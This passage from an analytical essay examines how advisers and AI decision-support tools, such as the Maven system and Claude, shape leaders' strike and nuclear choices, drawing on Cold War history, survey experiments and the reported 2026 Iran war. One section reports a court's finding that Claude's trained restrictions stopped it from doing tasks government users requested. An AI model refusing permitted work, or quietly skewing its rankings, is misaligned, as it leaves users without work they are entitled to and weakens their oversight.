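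The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for 12 years to obtain the report, concluded that the war scare was real. The National Security Archive (2018) published Soviet documents, including a speech by Andropov from Ukrainian KGB archives. It interpreted them as showing that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a first strike under cover of that autumn's exercises.

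Miles thinks the Soviet leadership never seriously expected an attack. The Politburo's first two meetings after the Able Archer exercise, on 15 and 24 November, dealt mainly with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention, and a first deputy foreign minister said he had not heard of it. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. In September, when a Soviet warning satellite falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles, the duty officer dismissed the alarm and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles also points out that most accounts of a near-war depend on Gordievsky, and that no one has found the urgent telegram he remembered receiving during the exercise.

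Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Former officials had reason to deny that they had nearly panicked, and most KGB files are still closed. Andropov, by then the country's leader, was gravely ill and away from the Kremlin, so the Politburo's agenda may not show everything he heard, although his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits. Accounts also disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, which would be an odd time for people who feared a real strike to stand down. The Board found evidence that some measures lasted a day or two longer.

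Andropov's statements conflict. In July 1981, two months after his warning to the KGB conference, he told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He may have exaggerated the threat at the conference to make his officers work harder. On balance, the documents support the view that parts of the intelligence services and the armed forces were really worried, but there is little sign that the Politburo expected an attack that week.

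American leaders had poor information too. Reagan's daily intelligence briefings did not mention Able Archer. In two 1984 estimates, intelligence analysts stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, while admitting that they knew little about how those leaders thought. The Board wanted estimates to set out each plausible explanation with a rough probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it, much as Kaysen had asked for ranges in 1961. An analyst who saw only a 20 per cent chance that Soviet fear was real might still advise a less provocative exercise, because ignoring a real fear could lead to war.

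### What reached the Politburo

The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo results from the model once a month. The Board could not establish how far these results influenced the Politburo's thinking. It found no sign that the model was part of any military plan, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. No public document shows Politburo members debating a score or choosing an option because of one.

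However, one passage in the report says that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. Censors removed the words before it, which may have identified the source and how reliable it was. The report's summary also describes the model as a way to warn when a Soviet pre-emptive attack "might be justified", while the main text describes it as a way to predict an American one. If the summary is right, the threshold of 40 was close to a recommendation to act, and an adviser who chose the weights would have had some control over when leaders discussed a first strike.

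Soviet leaders gained faster ways to use nuclear weapons in these years. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By October 1980 they could launch within three hours, and by the mid-1980s within 20 minutes. In January 1983 the armed forces added a special alert condition for a surprise attack already under way. But the work on submarines began before the KGB sent out its RYAN orders, and the new American missiles would have been reason enough for both changes. The Board does not attribute either change to the model.

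The timing also suggests that the score had limited influence. By 1984 it stood at 45, only five points above the critical threshold, yet by the middle of that year KGB officers in Moscow and London sensed that headquarters was losing interest in a surprise attack. In November the Soviets agreed to return to arms talks. In January 1985 an officer from the London station asked a senior colleague in Moscow about RYAN, and the colleague answered with an expletive.

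## Experiments that give people a menu of nuclear strikes

The Soviet files do not show whether any leader acted differently because of the computer model's score. Researchers can test for such an effect by giving similar people different lists of options and comparing their choices. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, had volunteers play the president facing an apparent Russian nuclear attack. Another team, which included the psychologist Paul Slovic, asked nearly 3,000 Americans whether to use a nuclear weapon to end a war with Iran. Both projects study the last step, choosing from a finished list, and use students, policy professionals and paid survey respondents in place of a head of government.

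### The Nuclear Biscuit

Weiner and Kütt named their virtual-reality simulation the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries a president's launch codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes going through it as a reporter for the Guardian. A siren interrupts a quiet day in the Oval Office, and an officer leads the president to an underground situation room. A voice says that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably aimed at the silos that hold America's intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). About 2 million Americans would die. A general from Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, points to a clock that has 12 minutes and 44 seconds left of the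 original 15. An aide then opens a briefcase and lays out three sheets of paper:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited counterforce | Missile silos, major submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full-scale counterforce | A larger attack on nuclear forces | 10–25 million |
| Third option | Also the leadership and industries that sustain the war | 30–45 million |

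Even the mildest option would kill more than twice as many people as the incoming attack. None of the three options was to wait or do nothing, but participants could refuse them all. Borger did, and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed, which proved that the attack was real.

The simulated advisers pushed the other way. The general warned that if the president did not decide before the clock reached zero, "we will lose our entire ICBM force". *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) reports a warning that began with the same words, so it was evidently part of the script. The general's warning describes inaction only as a loss and omits the American submarines at sea, which an attack on silos would not touch. Another aide asked Borger how he would face the country if he failed to respond. The aides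 gave reasons to wait only when he asked questions. When he asked whether hackers could have faked the attack alert, they said nobody could be sure, and his national security adviser recalled a recent cyberattack on the warning network.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds, which sounds lower. The two accounts may cover different groups, or treat delayed orders like Borger's differently. Neither gives a count for each option, which would provide a natural test of the compromise effect because the three strikes increase in size. Such a count could be drawn from the transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews that Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited for *Nuclear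 Biscuit*, with release set for 1 December 2025.

Weiner told Borger that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some probably picked an option just to end the experience. Borger himself found the pressure to choose from the Pentagon's list "almost overwhelming". He pointed out that 15 minutes is too short to show a president every feasible alternative, so whoever shortens the list has great power over the result.

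The simulation has a policy purpose as well as a scientific one. In *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, its main funder, the disarmament campaign Global Zero, calls for phasing out ICBMs. The scenario has a deadline because those missiles are vulnerable. A real president could face the same deadline, but a crisis without it might lead to fewer launches.

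### A list that includes "don't launch"

Weiner has also run a survey experiment on the missing fourth sheet. Some people chose only among strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that more people declined to launch when they saw that option, and that the additional refusals came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner concludes that these people had wanted not to launch but lacked the presence of mind to reject the whole list.

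Another possible explanation is that some respondents assumed they had to choose one of the listed answers. That is less of a problem for a president, who can tell a general to bring other options. The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente give no percentages in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. They say only that "many" people choose not to launch when that option is listed and that "most" retaliate when it isn't. In early 2026 they still listed the full study as a manuscript.

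### The Iran surveys

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024, before the war of 2026. They used a scenario that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino wrote for a 2017 study and modelled on President Truman's decision to bomb Japan. In it, Iran sinks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors, and the United States invades. The United States will win, but more of its troops will die on the way to Tehran. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs gives the president a report that makes no recommendation but includes the option of a nuclear strike on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to end the war quickly.

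Respondents chose between continuing the ground war and launching the strike. Slovic and colleagues varied how many Americans the ground war would kill, and whether the strike would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Each combination went to about 200 people. The counts in the study's supplement give these levels of support for a strike:

| Expected American deaths in the ground war | Support if the strike kills 100,000 | Support if the strike kills 2 million |
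|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

It is reasonable to care more about 40,000 deaths than about 100. The first three rows are odd, though, because killing twenty times as many civilians made no clear difference there. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, the loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. At higher troop losses, many people seem to have compared the two death tolls as a ratio. One respondent found five Iranian deaths for each American death "more acceptable to stomach" than a hundred.

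The left-hand column, the expected number of American deaths, matters most to the question of who shapes a leader's choice. In a real crisis, a military staff would forecast this number. Raising it from 100 to 20,000 more than doubled support for the smaller strike, even though the strike itself stayed the same. This result parallels the agenda-setter model, in which an adviser gains by making the fallback look worse.

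Two more surveys tested framing more directly. In these, the strike cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000, instead of from 8,000 to zero. Fewer people supported it, although it still saved 8,000 lives. A briefer could therefore get different answers about the same plan by mentioning only the 8,000 people saved or only the 12,000 who would still die.

### Adding a second strike

Later in the survey, respondents learned that the military had revised its plan to offer two targets in the city. A strike on one would kill 100,000 civilians and a strike on the other 2 million. Everyone now had the same three choices, but half of them had first considered only the smaller strike and half only the larger one. Each half had about 1,230 people, not counting the extra pair of surveys.

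| Strike considered first | Support for it at first | Support for either strike later | Smaller strike | Larger strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

Daniel Post, who co-wrote the study and formerly advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, told Scientific American that listing different options is enough to raise the chance of nuclear use. The magazine called this a decoy effect, in which a worse option makes another look better. The published article makes a more cautious claim. The first row is the true test of a decoy, and it shows that total support hardly changed when the larger strike was added to a list that already had the smaller one. Of roughly 840 people who had rejected the smaller strike, 39 accepted it once the larger one was also listed. Another 36 people, who had accepted the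 smaller strike, switched back to the ground war, some of them apparently repelled by seeing the two death tolls together.

Support rose by 12.4 percentage points in the second row, partly because some people will accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million, and they could not say so until the smaller strike was on the list. In the first group, which was offered only the smaller strike, 31.6 per cent accepted it. If people had fixed views, adding that strike to the second group's list should have raised support from 27.6 per cent to about 32 per cent, but it reached 40 per cent. So about 4 points of the rise come from a less deadly option being available, and about 8 seem to come from having considered the deadlier one first. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

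The order of the options therefore mattered more than the list itself. Both groups ended with the same three choices and the same facts, but their support for nuclear use differed by almost 8 points, far more than chance would produce in groups this large. Slovic and colleagues conclude that opponents of a limited strike are more likely to accept it when it appears alongside a more extreme one, but the results from their first group are weak evidence for that. An adviser who wanted the smaller strike would have gained almost nothing by adding a bigger one to the list, as Pentagon officials reportedly did for Trump, but could have gained a good deal by presenting the bigger one first and then offering to scale it down. The study had no group that saw all three choices from the start, which would have made the test cleaner.

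The same figures bear on the old dispute over whether smaller nuclear options are safer. Adding the smaller strike made nuclear use more common in the second group, but most people who had wanted to kill 2 million switched to killing 100,000. If a president decided as a randomly chosen respondent would, expected Iranian deaths from nuclear weapons would fall from about 552,000 to about 137,000. This estimate leaves out escalation. In the story, Iran has no nuclear weapons to fire back, whereas the people who argued with Kaysen and Kissinger had the Soviet Union in mind.

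Respondents' choices also varied with their attitudes. Slovic and colleagues measured punitiveness by counting how many of eight views, such as support for the death penalty, each person held. The most punitive respondents were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to support a strike, and differences between Republicans and Democrats mostly disappeared among people with similar scores. People who said it mattered that 100,000 deaths were better than 2 million were about 46 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller strike. But they answered that question after choosing, so some were probably justifying their choice.

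### How far volunteers resemble presidents

Post, Slovic and McDermott argue in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* that presidents and generals have the same brains as everyone else, and that expertise does not make them immune. They cite a military sample in which 89 per cent said they would feel high levels of anger after a serious attack on the United States, and 29 per cent high levels of fear. Anger tends to make people take more risks. But the officers were predicting their own feelings, so their answers do not show that officers or presidents respond to a list of strikes as the public does.

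Presidents may have had little of the practice that might protect them. Borger reports that Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for a nuclear decision. That depends on what counts as realistic, since Nixon joined an exercise aboard the flying command post in 1969. A policy professional who takes part in the headset experiment may be nearly as prepared for this one task as a new president.

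The headset is less of an obstacle than it sounds. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, participants in a simulated obedience experiment showed bodily signs of stress although they knew the scene was artificial. But a volunteer still knows that nobody will die. Presidents also have to consider their political careers, allies and place in history, and they have usually spent longer with the advisers whose claims they must judge. Obama, for example, noticed that his three options on Afghanistan amounted to the same option.

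The percentages in these studies are therefore poor predictions of what a president would do. About 56 per cent of respondents backed the smaller strike to save 20,000 troops in the 2017 study, compared with 46 per cent in 2024, so results vary even among the public. Every president since Truman has declined to use nuclear weapons, including in wars that killed tens of thousands of Americans. Differences between groups who saw different versions of the survey are more likely to apply to presidents, at least in direction, because both groups differ from presidents in the same ways.

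Researchers can also reach politicians and their senior staff. In a separate round of demonstrations, Weiner and Kütt took the simulation to Congress, where representatives of both parties and more than 30 senior staff members tried it, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. British parliamentarians have answered survey experiments on nuclear use, but that study was not designed to test menus. Oxford's DPIR, in *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision-making*, describes it as a test of whether public opinion influences officials.

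### The clock and the menu

In the Nuclear Biscuit, participants faced a countdown, a siren, insistent advisers and a list of options that did not include restraint. Any of these could have produced a high launch rate. The countdown adds stress, but it also gives participants a reason to launch, because in the scenario the United States will lose its land-based missiles if they wait. Even a calm person with an hour to think might decide to launch. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the project as one experiment and two controlled observations, and says the results cast doubt on the idea that a president would decide rationally. The launch rate alone cannot establish that, or show how much the menu contributed to the result.

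The surveys had no siren or countdown, so they isolate the effect of the menu better than the simulation does. The differences between groups came from the forecasts, the options and their order. Time pressure could plausibly make those effects stronger, but the surveys did not test this. Researchers could test it by running the simulation with and without the countdown, and with and without a sheet marked "do not launch", and comparing all four versions.

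None of the participants took advice from an AI system. The experiments show that members of the public change their minds about nuclear use depending on which forecast they read, whether the list of options mentions restraint, and which strike they consider first. Whoever drafts a briefing determines all three, and software that drafted one would too, even if the briefing, like the chairman's report in the Iran story, made no recommendation.

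Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. Weiner's survey supports the idea, and the change would take almost no effort. But it may not be enough. Every list in the Iran surveys included the option of continuing a war that the United States was going to win, and 40 per cent of the people who had first considered the larger strike still chose a nuclear weapon.

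## AI planning tools in the 2026 war with Iran and in nuclear command

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, American officers had an AI system to consult when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Most public evidence about Maven concerns Central Command, whose staff find targets and plan strikes. Journalists have also described briefings at which Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, gave Donald Trump military options, but no public account shows that AI shaped those options.

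### What Maven takes in and produces

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google, an early contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards. The software now puts drone and satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS.

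Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. When an officer selects a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the attack and watch the result in the same program.

Maven also has a large language model, which until 2026 was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Users can ask it questions about documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the government's mapping agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can find patterns in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

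Two newspapers, both citing unnamed people, reported how military commands used Claude against Iran. The Washington Post cited three people familiar with Maven, two of whom said that before the war Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The News International reprinted the story, and the blogger Reece (2026) quoted this passage. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Central Command and other headquarters used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Central Command declined to comment on which systems it was using, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026).

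Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven could go from finding a target to "coming up with a course of action". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that this meant the route of attack, the munitions and similar details for the unit making the strike. The phrase can mislead because the options that reach a president are much broader, such as whether to bomb a few missile sites or fight for a month. Software could write thousands of courses of action for strike units without giving the president any more options.

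### Speed, staff numbers and errors

Cooper said that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, repeats his claim in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). She also cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that threat warnings used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach a cockpit and now take two or three seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a more modest estimate for targeting, saying that information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. All these figures come from press reports or from people who use or oversee the system, and none is supported by published timings.

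The best-known staffing comparison comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, before the war. About 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison covers only finding and striking urgent targets and leaves out the people who collect the intelligence and maintain the software, so it does not show that Central Command needed only a hundredth of the people in 2026.

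The count of 1,000 targets on the first day is also a poor measure of how fast Maven finds targets, because planners had been building the list before the war. The later pace is more informative, with American forces hitting more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But it reflects what the whole force could do, since it depended on aircraft, munitions and crews as well as software.

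Fast AI systems can also spread old mistakes. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children, while Klare puts the toll at more than 170. According to Klare, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the school as part of a military base, and that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Both explanations can be true, since someone failed to update the map and the software may then have passed the error on. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, who advised the government on reducing civilian harm, says such deaths often come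 from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He adds that AI copying existing tasks can speed up such errors.

### From sensors to the Situation Room

The evidence that AI played a part gets weaker at each step closer to the president.

| Step | Reported use of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | Labelling objects and merging sources | Documented by Cooper and Stanley |
| Suggesting targets | Listing and ranking hundreds before the war | Unnamed sources, though officials confirm that Maven identifies targets |
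| Matching weapons to targets | Proposing units, munitions and routes | Documented by Stanley |
| Assessing intelligence and simulating battles | Claude at several headquarters | Unnamed sources |
| Designing campaign options at Central Command | Possible, since the staff had the tools | Inferred |
| Review by the Joint Staff | The Joint Staff uses Maven, but its use for this review is unknown | Inferred |
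| Review by the defence secretary's staff and the National Security Council | None reported | No public evidence |
| Briefing the president, and his decision | None reported | No public evidence |

Secrecy probably explains some of the gaps. A planner may well have asked Claude to summarise a draft that later became a slide for Trump, without anyone outside knowing.

Cooper briefed Trump before the war, during the American-Iranian talks in Geneva, with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, present. The options ranged from limited strikes on missile launchers and nuclear sites to a broad, sustained operation against many more sites, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief Briefs Trump on Iran Military Options Amid Ongoing Geneva Talks*. Maven could have affected which options were feasible, because a commander whose staff can prepare and update thousands of targets can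 tell a president that a large campaign is ready, when a slower staff might have had to ask for more time. This is plausible, but the United States fought large air campaigns long before Maven, and no published draft or testimony shows that the broad option depended on it.

After a ceasefire in April, Cooper gave Trump options for a "short and powerful" wave of strikes on Iran's remaining forces, leadership and infrastructure, according to a Fox News report relayed in *CENTCOM chief briefs Trump on possible final blow against Iran* (News, 2026). Here too, the public account names the targets and weapons but not the tools planners used.

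The closest link between target lists and presidential advice comes from July, when American forces bombed Iran for two weeks to stop attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Cooper then told the White House that they had hit most of the targets on the list and urged a halt, according to an Axios report summarised in Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). If Maven helped write that list, it had some influence on when Cooper thought the bombing should end. Diplomacy led by Oman and a shortage of interceptor missiles also influenced Trump's decision to pause, and his advisers probably did too. Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026) describes a White House meeting that week at which Caine and Vice President JD Vance raised concerns about escalation.

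The July episode also casts doubt on the idea that faster target production pushes leaders towards more bombing. Klare writes that Maven can process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so Cooper should not have run short if speed had been the main constraint. He seems to have lacked targets worth hitting, which faster processing cannot supply. By October he was back at the White House with options for resuming major strikes. *CENTCOM Chief Briefs Trump on Options for Bombing Iran* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an Axios report that Central Command's leaders and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were the strongest backers of a new campaign. Cooper was arguing in person for what he wanted, a way of influencing leaders that long predates AI.

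Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that systems like Maven serve mainly to produce as many targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". On this view, AI makes continued bombing more attractive without changing the list of options, because a daily count of destroyed targets looks like progress. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers, so the count was a bad guide to success. However, Feldstein was not present when leaders made these decisions, and American commanders in Vietnam also measured success by counting, without AI.

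### What the supplier can change

A government that uses a company's model for planning also depends on the company. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms allowing "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the military went on using it against Iran.

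Two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one designation unlawful. She pointed out that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

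In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way abroad. The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require malice.

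Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticises the ruling. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude once it was in use, and Anthropic had fixed the refusals. The court still upheld the designation because the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The firm warns that this reasoning could apply to many other contractors, such as a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

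The majority's point about influence is right, whatever its legal merits, and it applies to every company that trains a model for a government. A supplier affects the advice through the examples it trains on, the principles it teaches and the requests it makes the model refuse. Palantir also has influence because it builds the screens on which officers compare their choices. Both the model's supplier and Palantir can affect what a planner sees at the start of the advisory process, though neither has a seat on the National Security Council's committees.

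Refusals are the least worrying form of this influence, since the officer can see that the model has refused and ask somebody else. A change in how the model ranks options is harder to notice. If training made a model slightly more or less cautious about civilian deaths, an option might drop from third place to fourth and not appear on a screen that shows three. The examples in the court's summary of its decision are refusals and a contract dispute, and no public evidence shows that Claude skewed the ranking of options on Iran. Replacing Claude would not remove the problem, because the next model will have its own training.

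Replacing the software also proved harder for the Pentagon than replacing a general is for a president. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that it had relied on a single AI vendor and that adding others to classified systems took a lot of work. It has since reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Several AI models could serve as rivals in the agenda-setter model's sense, since an officer who gets different rankings from two of them has a reason to look closer. They would be weaker rivals than they appear if they all get the same data through Maven. Stanley's office said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). When regional commands and the Joint Staff work from one platform, an error in it can mislead both the people who write a plan and the people who check it.

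Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

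### Nuclear command and control

Much less is publicly known about AI in nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, inform the leader and carry out a nuclear order. Most of the public information comes from officials' statements and outside analysts' judgments. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written about AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear use they named was protecting command networks from cyberattack, which does not directly affect a president's options.

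General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. He also called for research into how AI might enter those decisions indirectly, which seems to me the more likely route. For example, Maven or a similar system might report that a nuclear power's missile launchers are leaving their bases. If an analyst confirmed the report and it went into the president's briefing, the system's output would affect whether the president thinks an attack is coming, even though nobody had installed AI in the nuclear command system.

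Other nuclear states disclose even less. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, which leaves open what software may do before a decision to use them. Kahn and colleagues list China and Russia among the powers experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, but they are discussing conventional war. Former Soviet officers have described Perimeter, a system from the 1980s built to pass on launch orders if a nuclear attack cut off the leadership. There is no public evidence that Russia has added machine learning to it. Israel has used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, also in a conventional war. Little is publicly known about any AI that would inform a nuclear decision in Britain, France, India, Pakistan or North Korea either.

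AI could affect nuclear decisions even if it is kept out of nuclear command. Software that finds missile launchers for conventional strikes could also find nuclear-armed ones, and so make it look possible to destroy them before they fire. Planners might then offer a president a disarming first strike that they would once have ruled out. New intelligence had made Kaysen's raid look possible in the same way. A rival that feared such a strike might spread out its launchers in a crisis, or fire them early.

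The war with Iran suggests that such a strike would be very hard to carry out. After 38 days of bombing more than 13,000 targets with Maven's help, Cooper's options still included strikes on Iran's remaining military assets, and the Pentagon was considering a new missile that could hit the surviving launchers. Against a nuclear power, a few surviving launchers would be enough for disaster. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each launcher, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. A briefer could accurately tell a president that the first plan would destroy about 95 per cent of the enemy's launchers, or that it would almost certainly leave some able to fire.

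## Experiments on people who receive advice from AI

When Maven draws a yellow box around a suspected missile launcher, an officer has to decide whether the label is correct. The officer may accept it too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when the software is more reliable than the alternative, which is called algorithm aversion. Several teams have looked for these errors, or related attitudes, among cadets, soldiers, senior officers and security officials. Most of the experiments concern single targets or tactical decisions, near the bottom of the chain of advice, and none tested a head of government.

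Aversion to automated advice gets less attention than automation bias but can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

### West Point cadets and the enemy aircraft

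In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then recommended an answer, and the cadets could keep their own or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. About half of the recommendations were wrong by design. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

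In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Changing an answer to match wrong advice from the AI counted as automation bias, and failing to follow correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

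These percentages are shares of all rounds, but only about half the rounds contained wrong advice, so the chance that a wrong recommendation would mislead someone was about twice as high. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated this chance at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Neither group treated AI and human advisers significantly differently. The cadets, however, changed their answers almost twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing.

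Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps cadets resist bad advice, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so part of the public's "automation bias" may have been sensible. However, adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups. The cadets also knew much more about AI, but that knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for other factors. The remaining difference could come from military training, from the kind of person West Point admits, or from the three years between the surveys.

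Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but their table probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. That cadet had nothing to change but would still count as not following correct advice, which would make cadets seem to discount good advice more often than they did. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, so about 524 rounds would have included AI advice, close to the 516 in the table.

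The cadets should have received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and they changed their answers in 29 of them. If they were as accurate as they had been in practice, they began only about 60 of those rounds with a wrong answer, so by this rough calculation they took correct advice about half the time when they needed it. The same calculation for the public gives about one time in five. On these figures, the cadets were better than the public at both using good advice and resisting bad advice, and the experiment is weak evidence of widespread algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

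The experiment may also understate automation bias in a real headquarters, because the AI in the aircraft task was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system give correct answers for months has less reason to check its next answer.

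### Deciding whether to strike

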